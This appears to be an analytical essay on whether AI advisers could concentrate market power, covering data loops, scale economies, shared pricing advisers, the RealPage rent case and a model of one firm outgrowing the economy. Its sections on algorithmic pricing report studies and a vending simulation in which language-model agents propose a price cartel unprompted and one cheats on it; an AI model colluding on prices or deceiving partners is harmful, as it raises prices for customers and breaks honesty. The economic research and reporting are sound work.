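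An AI adviser could learn from all its clients together and from each client's own history. Learning about a single client makes it harder for that client to leave, since a new adviser would have to start again. Hagiu and Wright show that when an adviser learns in both ways, customers care about one another's choices. A client that expects to stay for years wants the adviser that will learn fastest, which is the one it expects everyone else to pick. A supplier could then keep its lead partly because each client expects the others to choose it.

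*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) focuses on how the value of data changes as a firm grows. In the model, data helps a firm predict which way of producing its goods will work best. Better predictions make the firm more productive, so it sells more and collects more data. While data is scarce, this loop gives increasing returns, but it can also trap a firm that has little data, because the firm earns little, produces little and so collects little new data. Some firms sell at a loss to collect more data and escape the trap, which helps explain why so many apps are free.

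The returns to data eventually diminish. If observations are independent and equally noisy, ten of them cut the expected squared error of a forecast by 90% compared with one, but the next 90 remove only another 9% of the original error. The error cannot fall below zero, data cannot predict pure chance, and old data goes stale as the world changes. Data alone therefore cannot sustain growth in this model, although it can if firms use it for research and development. The firms in the model are too small to affect prices, so it cannot show one of them taking over a market. But the model suggests that data adds less to a firm's growth as the firm gets bigger.

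A large retailer that adopts the AI already has millions of sales records and would learn little from a million more, which is fairly reassuring. A supplier that pools the results of its clients' mergers may get increasing returns from new data for a long time, because such data is scarce. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that access to data does not currently keep new AI developers out, because they can get training data from open sources or buy it. That seems right for the text and images used to train a general model, but nobody sells a large file of other companies' confidential merger plans and their results.

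### Reinvested profits and pooled capital

A firm that earns 20% a year on its capital can grow by 20% if it reinvests everything, but by only 10% if it pays out half. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites economists who think growth depends critically on retained earnings, the profits a firm keeps after wages, taxes, depreciation, interest and dividends. If they are right, competition favours the firms that keep the most, whatever their managers want.

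Pueyo extends this to a limiting case in a thought experiment with extremely advanced AI and hardly any political limits on markets. In it, firms that pay nobody outcompete firms that pay their owners, until even the rich get nothing from the companies they nominally own. But shareholders would have to give up their dividends without replacing the board, and it is not obvious why they would.

Retained profits protect a leader only if its rivals cannot raise money elsewhere, and rivals in the AI industry seem able to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Some of a leader's profits also go to its suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of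 the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. An AI company that spent its profits on computing power was therefore also enriching Nvidia, as were its competitors.

Acquisitions can work faster, since they add sales immediately and remove a company that might have copied the leader. They do not have to be formal takeovers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with the startups Adept and Character.ai.

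Buying other companies makes a firm richer only if it pays less for them than they are worth to it. When several bidders have equally good advisers, they will bid the price up until the seller collects most of the gain. A firm with a uniquely good adviser could do much better by buying badly run companies and running them well. Private-equity firms already try something similar by adding small businesses, such as optometry practices and car washes, to larger ones they own. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that these add-on deals rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. This increase came before ChatGPT, so cheap credit and ordinary management methods may explain much of it.

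Outside investors could strengthen the loop. If one AI adviser clearly picked better investments than all the others, savers would have good reason to move their money to a fund run by whoever controlled it. The fund could then grow much faster than it would from its returns alone. A fund with 1% of all invested money that earned 12% a year, while everyone else earned 7%, would need about 100 years to reach half. If savers noticed its results and switched, it could get there in a fraction of the time. Millions of people would still own the money, but a few managers would decide which companies got funding and how to vote the shares.

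Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, predict a similar outcome for another reason. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero and the people who produce it earn little. Most of the benefit goes to those with enough capital to exploit the information on a large scale. AI makes this worse by making it easier to extract value from other people's work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li see no natural limit to this concentration, because they expect any two companies to be more powerful combined than apart. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity".

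That last step seems too strong. Mergers often disappoint, and large investors drive up the price of what they buy, so a strategy that earns 12% on $1 billion may earn far less on $1 trillion. Savers also have little reason to put everything into one fund if a second adviser is nearly as good. Capital would pool under a few people only if the best adviser stayed clearly better than the alternatives, even while managing very large sums.

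### Scale economies in AI

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while running it for one more customer costs comparatively little. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A supplier that spends $1 billion on a model has to recover $100 from each customer if it has 10 million, but only $10 if it has 100 million. The supplier with more customers can charge less or spend more on its next model. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a supplier can spread the cost over many industries.

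Training costs have been rising so fast that they could reduce the number of suppliers the market can support. Korinek and Vipra use an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year. If AI customers bring in $100 billion a year after running costs, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop, the market can support ten suppliers. If development costs then triple each year while revenue after running costs doubles, the market can support six suppliers after one year and four after two. If both triple, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether development costs or revenue will grow faster.

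They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which an AI company with better internal models can develop the next model faster and may pull further ahead, as long as progress does not get harder too quickly. If each new model makes research 50% faster but its successor takes 20% more work, development time falls by a fifth with every generation. If the successor takes 50% more work, development time stays the same.

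A rival can fall further behind without slowing down if new generations of models arrive faster. A laboratory that stays six months behind is half a generation behind when a generation takes a year, but two generations behind when it takes three months. METR's finding that Anthropic's faster progress came from models it had not released matters more for this loop than any sales figure, because the leader can benefit from a model without selling it, and competitors cannot copy a model they have never seen.

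So far, rivals have copied leading models quickly. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking, and several of those models were free to download. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. When users compared answers from OpenAI's and Google's top models, they preferred OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI's lead in sales was larger than its lead in quality, with products based on its models holding about 69% of the market at the end of 2023.

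Today's fierce competition in AI could still end in monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also competed at a loss for years before the one or few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, likewise describe strong competition that could end with a handful of companies in control. A chatbot user gains little when someone else signs up, so AI lacks one of the forces that drove those earlier markets. But unlike those platforms, AI models have training costs that triple every year, and they can do much more to help write their own replacements. Of the four loops, this self-improvement has the best chance of outpacing diffusion.

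### Why do firms stop growing?

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A car maker that bought every hour of work separately would constantly have to find workers, negotiate and write contracts. It saves money by employing people and telling them what to do. But management has costs too, and managers make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else.

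Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives another reason why nobody can manage everything from one office. He was arguing against economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy. Much of the knowledge behind good decisions is local or hard to put into words, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey. Hayek thought nobody could collect it all in time to use it, so decisions should stay with the people who have it.

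Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI could weaken both obstacles. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and process far more data than any group of managers can. In their model, a headquarters and local managers decide who should own the local businesses, such as cafes. Central ownership makes the cafes easier to coordinate, but local ownership gives each manager a better reason to work on her own cafe, because she could still earn something if she fell out with headquarters.

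If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, local ownership is always better in this model. Headquarters can't coordinate cafes that it doesn't understand. If the knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to be better when:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of cafes, and K is how many of them headquarters can handle. λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her cafe with others. α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get on her own. If α is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only 50 of a chain's 100 cafes, coordination must make effort about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough.

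Some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These examples show that centralised decision-making works in retail, where a cash register records most of what headquarters needs to know. Other large retailers adopted similar systems.

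Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that favour leaving decisions with people or systems on the spot:

- Local people can still see or sense something that the data leaves out, or the case is too rare for AI to have learned from.
- A decision has to happen faster than a message can reach the centre and return.
- Events are so unpredictable that nobody can write adequate instructions in advance, even for another AI.
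- Privacy law, competition law or professional licensing keeps data or decisions apart, or people simply want a human to decide.

They expect these cases to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves, though they accept that local decision-making may work better in turbulent times. They also concede that AI could have the opposite effect if headquarters' expertise becomes easy to copy, because a local cafe could then have it without joining the chain. This possibility deserves more weight than they give it, since a cheap AI adviser is a way to sell that expertise to small firms.

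Their model compares ways of owning a given set of assets and includes no competing companies. It can explain why chains might grow, but not why one of them would take over the others. A company that bought all its suppliers would also have a problem with prices, because it could no longer check its internal costs against an outside price. This is a milder version of a problem Ludwig von Mises had raised in the debate that Hayek joined. Mises argued that a planner who owned all the factories would have no real market prices to show what a factory was worth.

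Coase's argument also supports the opposite prediction, that AI will make firms smaller. AI agents could search for suppliers, compare bids, negotiate, draft contracts and check deliveries, which would make markets much cheaper to use. Suppose a company does a piece of legal work in-house because that costs $100, while buying it from a law firm would cost $130. If AI cuts the in-house cost by half, to $50, and the cost of buying by 70%, to $39, the company will buy the work instead. Whether firms shrink depends on which cost falls further, and there is not yet good evidence on that.

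Smaller firms would not necessarily be weaker. A company that buys nearly everything it needs from other firms may employ very few people and still dominate its market. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite work by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not in staff. If thousands of small firms relied on one supplier's AI agents to trade with one another, that supplier could be more powerful than any of them.

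### What if every rival can buy the same adviser?

A superintelligent adviser should give a firm no lasting advantage if its rivals get the same adviser at about the same time and can use it equally well. If ten supermarkets all use it to cut their costs, competition will force them to cut their prices too, and their customers will get most of the benefit. This is a strong objection to the idea that an adopting firm could come to dominate, but it depends on both conditions.

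An earlier start is the most common exception and probably the weakest. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra think this put them ahead of their competitors. But at the growth rates used above, a one-year head start would raise a firm's share from 10% to only about 11.3%. The head start would matter much more if the firm used the year to start one of the loops, for example by collecting enough data to escape the trap that Farboodi and Veldkamp describe, or by buying a rival before its price rose.

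Private data can make the same adviser better for one firm than for another. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two competing firms that rent an AI model from the same provider and improve it with their own data. Such firms start with the same product but end up with different ones. How long the difference lasts depends on whether the weaker firm can collect similar data, and on how soon more data stops helping. A bank with 30 years of loan records has a real advantage over a new bank, but perhaps not over one with 20 years of records.

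Exclusive access is the most dangerous exception, and suppliers may earn more by offering it. Suppose each of the ten supermarkets would pay $10 million a year for an adviser they all have, because competition leaves them with so little of the benefit. A supermarket with exclusive access could keep its savings and might gain $300 million. The supplier would then earn more from one exclusive contract than from ten ordinary ones, as long as it charged more than $100 million.

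The supplier could not get that price if a competitor sold something nearly as good to the other nine. Equal access therefore depends more on competition between suppliers than on any supplier's goodwill. If that competition ended, the supplier might benefit more than the supermarket, since it could charge most of the $300 million or open its own supermarkets.

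## What happens if competing firms take advice from the same AI?

If ten supermarkets use the same AI adviser, their customers get most of the benefit only while the supermarkets keep competing. A shared adviser could weaken that competition without anyone agreeing to fix prices. Pricing software seems to have had a similar effect at German petrol stations, and American landlords are paying about $360 million to settle claims that they used common software to keep rents high. Competitors that gain together don't pull ahead of one another, so a shared adviser is more likely to create a powerful group of firms, or a powerful supplier, than one dominant firm among its users.

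### Two shops and one adviser

Suppose two sandwich shops face each other across a street, and each spends $4 to make a sandwich. Each shop sells 1,000 sandwiches a day, minus 200 for every dollar of its own price, plus 100 for every dollar of the other shop's price.

| Prices | Shop A's daily profit | Shop B's daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $6 | $800 | $800 |
| Both charge $7 | $900 | $900 |
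| A charges $6.25, B charges $7 | $1,012.50 | $675 |

Two managers who each take the other's price as given will end up at $6, where neither can earn more by changing price unless the other also changes price. Both would prefer $7, but at $7 each has a reason to undercut the other.

Suppose both managers ask the same AI what to charge. If the AI also takes the other shop's price as given, it will recommend $6. But if it works out that the other shop will get the same answer, it only needs to compare prices that both shops would charge, and the best of those is $7. Customers then pay a dollar more, even though the managers have never spoken to each other.

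The adviser could also learn from experience not to undercut. If shop A drops its price to $6.25, it earns an extra $112.50 on the first day. If shop B then cuts its price to $6 and A has to follow, each earns $100 a day less than before the cuts, so after two days at $6 A has lost more than it gained. Two different advisers can learn this too, and software makes it more likely because it reacts faster. If B responds within an hour of a ten-hour day, A gains only about $11 before the price war starts.

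The supplier's training could have the same effect. When A raises its price, some of its customers switch to B, so B earns more. An adviser trained to raise one client's profit will ignore B's gain, but one trained to raise the total profit of all its clients will include that gain and learn to recommend $7.

This outcome depends on both shops using the adviser. If only B used it and charged $7, A could undercut B, which would then earn $675, less than it earned at $6. The rise in market power would also not show up in the usual statistics, such as the Herfindahl index, which stays at 5,000 because each shop still has half the market. The supplier could then charge fees that take much of the extra $200 a day.

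Identical advice can also make competition fiercer. If the adviser tells both shops to open a branch at the same railway station, they will compete for the same commuters.

### What happens when software sets prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Their simulated firms set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program scores each possible price in each situation, updates the scores according to the profit it earns, and increasingly picks the price with the best score. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and sustained this by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The result held when the firms had different costs, when the number of firms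 changed, and when the market was uncertain.

A real shop might go bankrupt while its pricing software was still learning by trial and error, a risk that doesn't exist in a simulation. Language models might need less practice, because their training text already includes a great deal about price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether such models would arrive at high prices without instructions to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models collude in such experiments, under a variety of instructions and possibly after less practice than trial-and-error programs need.

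But most of these experiments pit a program against a near-copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one firm is less patient than the other. In the sandwich example, a shop gains from undercutting only if it values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 53 cents today, assuming the other shop responds by charging $6 from then on. Few healthy businesses are that impatient, though one that can't pay this week's wages might be. Firms that share an adviser resemble the near-copies in the experiments more than firms with different advisers do, so the results may be a better guide to shared advisers than to AI pricing in general.

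Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of one another's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors, in which language models with lasting memory ran firms that could sell several products. The firms divided the products among themselves without exchanging messages. An outsider might easily mistake this for ordinary specialisation.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around 2017. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its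 stations, because headquarters is less likely to be reacting to a single station's local conditions.

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had merely got better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues looked at markets with two stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, much as the sandwich example would predict.

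A 28% rise in a petrol station's margin adds little to what drivers pay. If the station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, its margin rises to about 10 cents and the price rises by less than 2%. It is also hard to tell whether stations in the same market used the same software or different programs that learned to avoid undercutting each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the first possibility, in which the software acts as a hub that coordinates the firms that adopt it. There is no comparable evidence yet for language models, because firms have only recently begun to use them to set prices.

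Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic set up its AI shopkeeper, has tried the opposite arrangement, with different models that can talk to each other. In its Vending-Bench simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In Arena, the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms.

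According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), the models were paying $1.50 for each drink when Sol proposed that none of them sell one for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin on each drink from 65 cents to 64 and made its machine the cheapest on the street. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

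So current models will propose a cartel without being asked, and at least one will also cheat on it. This was a small simulation with three models from three suppliers, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if all three machines had run on the same model. A model negotiating with copies of itself might more easily predict whether they would keep to an agreement.

### The RealPage case

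RealPage, a Texas software company, is the clearest real example of a shared adviser. Landlords gave its system information such as their rents and occupancy rates, and each day it recommended what to charge for their available apartments. Newsday notes that landlords did not have to follow the recommendations.

Renters began suing in late 2022, and their lawsuits named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters alleged that RealPage's system used confidential data from competing landlords, so each landlord could get recommendations based on its competitors' private figures. They said this kept rents artificially high.

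The US government brought its own case, and in November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company would stop basing its rent recommendations on sensitive nonpublic data shared among landlords. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor (Real Estate News, 2025). It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

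On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 property companies will pay $359.925 million into a fund for renters, according to a Swedish report, Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The companies deny doing anything illegal, and the court did not rule on whether they had. Realtid reports that RealPage is not part of these settlements and that the litigation against it continues, although Strupp presents the case as over. The District of Columbia has separately agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

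The payments are a poor measure of how much rents rose, because they mainly reflect what each side feared would happen at trial. The fund covers people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 to landlords using the software, according to Fox 9's *Minnesota renters*. If 10 million people claimed, each would get about $36 in total for the seven years, before legal fees.

Comparing buildings with and without RealPage's software would also fail to show whether it coordinated landlords, because good software might raise the rent simply because it detected a shortage of apartments that a manager had missed. The German study suggests a better test. If the software only predicted demand better, a landlord who adopted it should have raised rents whether or not the neighbours used it. If it coordinated landlords, rents should have risen most where many competitors used it.

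Removing confidential data would prevent the kind of coordination the renters alleged. It would do less to stop advisers from learning to avoid price wars, since Calvano's programs learned to do so without communicating. A superintelligent adviser might also estimate a competitor's private figures quite accurately from the competitor's advertisements and past prices.

### What a supplier can do to its clients

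An adviser on company strategy would see much more than rents. Suppose two of a supplier's clients want to buy the same company. The first tells its adviser it will pay no more than $900 million. The second, which would pay up to $1 billion, asks what it should bid. If the first client's limit reaches the second client's adviser, the second client can bid $901 million and save up to $99 million.

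A language model would carry one client's plans into another client's conversation only if the supplier stored and reused them, or trained a later model on them. A confidentiality clause can forbid both, but a client would find it hard to prove a breach, because a rival's bid of $901 million could just be a good guess. The supplier could also use the plans itself to decide which of its clients' industries to enter.

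AI companies already compete with some of their clients. Cursor, a popular coding tool, gives programmers access to models from several suppliers, including OpenAI, which sells its own coding tool, Codex. In August 2026 Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion, so Cursor then belonged to a direct competitor of OpenAI.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned xAI's use of OpenAI's models to generate training data, which is one way rivals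 can narrow a supplier's lead.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

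OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The agreement strengthens the protections around SpaceX's use of the models and their outputs, but the companies have not disclosed its financial terms.

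OpenAI has not explained the reversal in detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just paid $60 billion for. If so, the case is reassuring because each company needed the other. But an ordinary company that depended on one supplier for nearly all its advice would have much less bargaining power.

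Anthropic has cut off clients too. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later it ended OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. This hardly matters to a supermarket today, but an AI supplier that moved into retail might want a similar rule for supermarkets.

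### What limits the supplier's power

A contract can at least give a client time to find a replacement. Cursor got 76 days' notice, the maximum in its agreement, which might be enough to replace a coding model but not an adviser around which a company has reorganised its management. A client could negotiate a longer notice period and access to new models throughout it. Without that access, it could fall behind its competitors long before its existing service ended.

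Rival suppliers offer better protection, provided the client can switch to them. Cursor could easily cope with losing 5% of its traffic because it already used other models every day. A company that wants the same freedom has to keep its records in a form another adviser can use, and give that adviser enough real work to judge its quality. A firm under pressure to cut costs may decide not to spend money on this.

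Open models give companies more independence from suppliers, because companies can download and run them themselves, and a supplier can't take back a copy. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. But politics can also limit a company's choice. According to a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, covered in UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. The committees also think no American open model has the price and performance the market wants. A client could switch to an open model that lags behind the best closed ones, but it might then get worse advice than its competitors.

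Open models do little to prevent the pricing problem. If both sandwich shops download the same free model, no supplier can see their plans or cut them off, but both may still get advice to charge $7.

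## Could one firm outgrow the rest of the economy?

In theory, an AI company could grow until it produced more than the rest of the world combined. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then it would have to multiply its factories and robots faster than anyone ever has, before a competitor caught up. In late 2026 no company is close. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than a thousandth of world output, and they keep taking business from each other.

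### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson makes a detailed case for runaway growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He writes mainly about countries and covers companies in an appendix. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this would change if AI could do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build chips and robots, which would act as new workers and produce the output needed to build still more. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

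*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a related reason to expect faster growth. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. Once AI does as much thinking as people, the combined total should grow at closer to AI's pace.

Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation to show what happens when growth speeds up with size:

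Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant k times its output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One country produces $20 trillion a year and initially grows at 4%, while another produces $10 trillion and initially grows at 2%. After 20 years the first produces $100 trillion a year and the second about $17 trillion. After 24 years the first produces $500 trillion and the second about $19 trillion, so the first country's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 96%.

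A year later the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited time. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the equation holding indefinitely. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

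Trade makes it much harder for a leader to outgrow everyone else. If three $10 trillion countries trade freely, they work more like one $30 trillion economy, which would grow at 6% in the example and outgrow the $20 trillion leader. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter, but he thinks AI could lift its share past half, citing Britain's rise from 1% to 8% of world output between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 72%.

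### From a lead in AI to half the world's factories

A company starts from a far smaller share than the United States does. Forethought describes two steps by which it might still get there.

First, the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. Davidson expects AI to eventually do far more thinking than people, so this company would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

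The company would still need machines, buildings and vehicles, and other people own almost all of them. The second step is therefore to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before its AI monopoly ends. If competitors got equally good AI while still owning most of the factories, they would build more than the company, learn more from doing so, and improve faster.

Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy half of that. It could only build machines that build more machines. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion. (World output was $118 trillion last year, which would raise his $400 trillion to about $470 trillion, so the company would still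 pass it.)

Slower doubling changes the result completely. The last row of the table uses the smaller sum and shorter lead that Davidson later thought more plausible.

| Starting capital | Time to double | Length of the lead | Capital at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | One month | Nine months | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Three months | Nine months | $8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | One year | Nine months | $1.7 trillion |
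| $250 billion | One month | Six months | $16 trillion |

Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double once AI could do everything people can. At that rate, the company would end up with less than half a percent of the world's capital. He concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the economy but probably wouldn't.

He later added a correction that makes it more likely. His one-year estimate applied to when AI first matches people, but the company's AI would keep improving after that. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, study a period in which AI systems improve their own software without needing more chips. They estimate a 60% chance that it would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one. The company would then have much better AI to design its robots, and more time to experiment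 with them, before competitors caught up.

The correction came from a commenter on a second copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, who pointed out that the doubling time needn't be one month from the start. If every three doublings of production made the next one twice as fast, the first could take about 2.4 months and the company would still double its production nine times in nine months.

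After working through a new version of the model, Davidson said he would "still bet against" the company, though less confidently than before. The version he found most plausible gives the company a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in about a month at first and then faster. The capital would have to double every 17 days on average to grow from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months.

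The starting sum is the least far-fetched part. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. In November it went public and raised another $107.3 billion, including a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The two sums total about $239 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it does not own the data centres it leases. Self-copying robots are more far-fetched, because nobody has robots that can build copies of themselves in a month, or even in a year.

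### Does anyone have a monopoly on frontier AI?

The first step, a monopoly on frontier AI, would be easier to spot than the second, because a company with a monopoly should not be losing customers to competitors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by 2025, behind Anthropic's 32% and ahead of Google's 20%. The article gives no source for these figures.

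PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales then passed OpenAI's in 2026, helped by its coding tool. OpenAI recovered some ground in September with GPT-6, until customers responded less warmly to GPT-6.2. These changes in sales don't show which company has the best model, so they would miss a lead that a company kept to itself. Anthropic was already using better models than it sold when METR investigated it.

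Open models lag further behind. Some had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024, so they needed at most 20 months to catch up. That comparison is two years old, and the lag may have changed. But if it is still close to that long, open models would arrive too late to break a nine-month monopoly, and other leading laboratories would have to stop it.

For now those laboratories compete by cutting prices, which a monopolist would have little reason to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) partly credits "aggressive price cuts" for OpenAI's recovery. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two other models in its range.

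Competitors may also be paying Anthropic for the chance to copy its AI. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). On the revenue Anthropic reported for the first nine months, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, though nobody knows how much of the money came from them. The estimate suggests that it is hard for a company to sell its AI widely while keeping competitors from learning from it.

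### How large are the AI companies?

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to file accounts before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from anonymous sources.

| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Company filing |
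| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI, annualized, November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

The filed figures up to June come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The last row comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly moved in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

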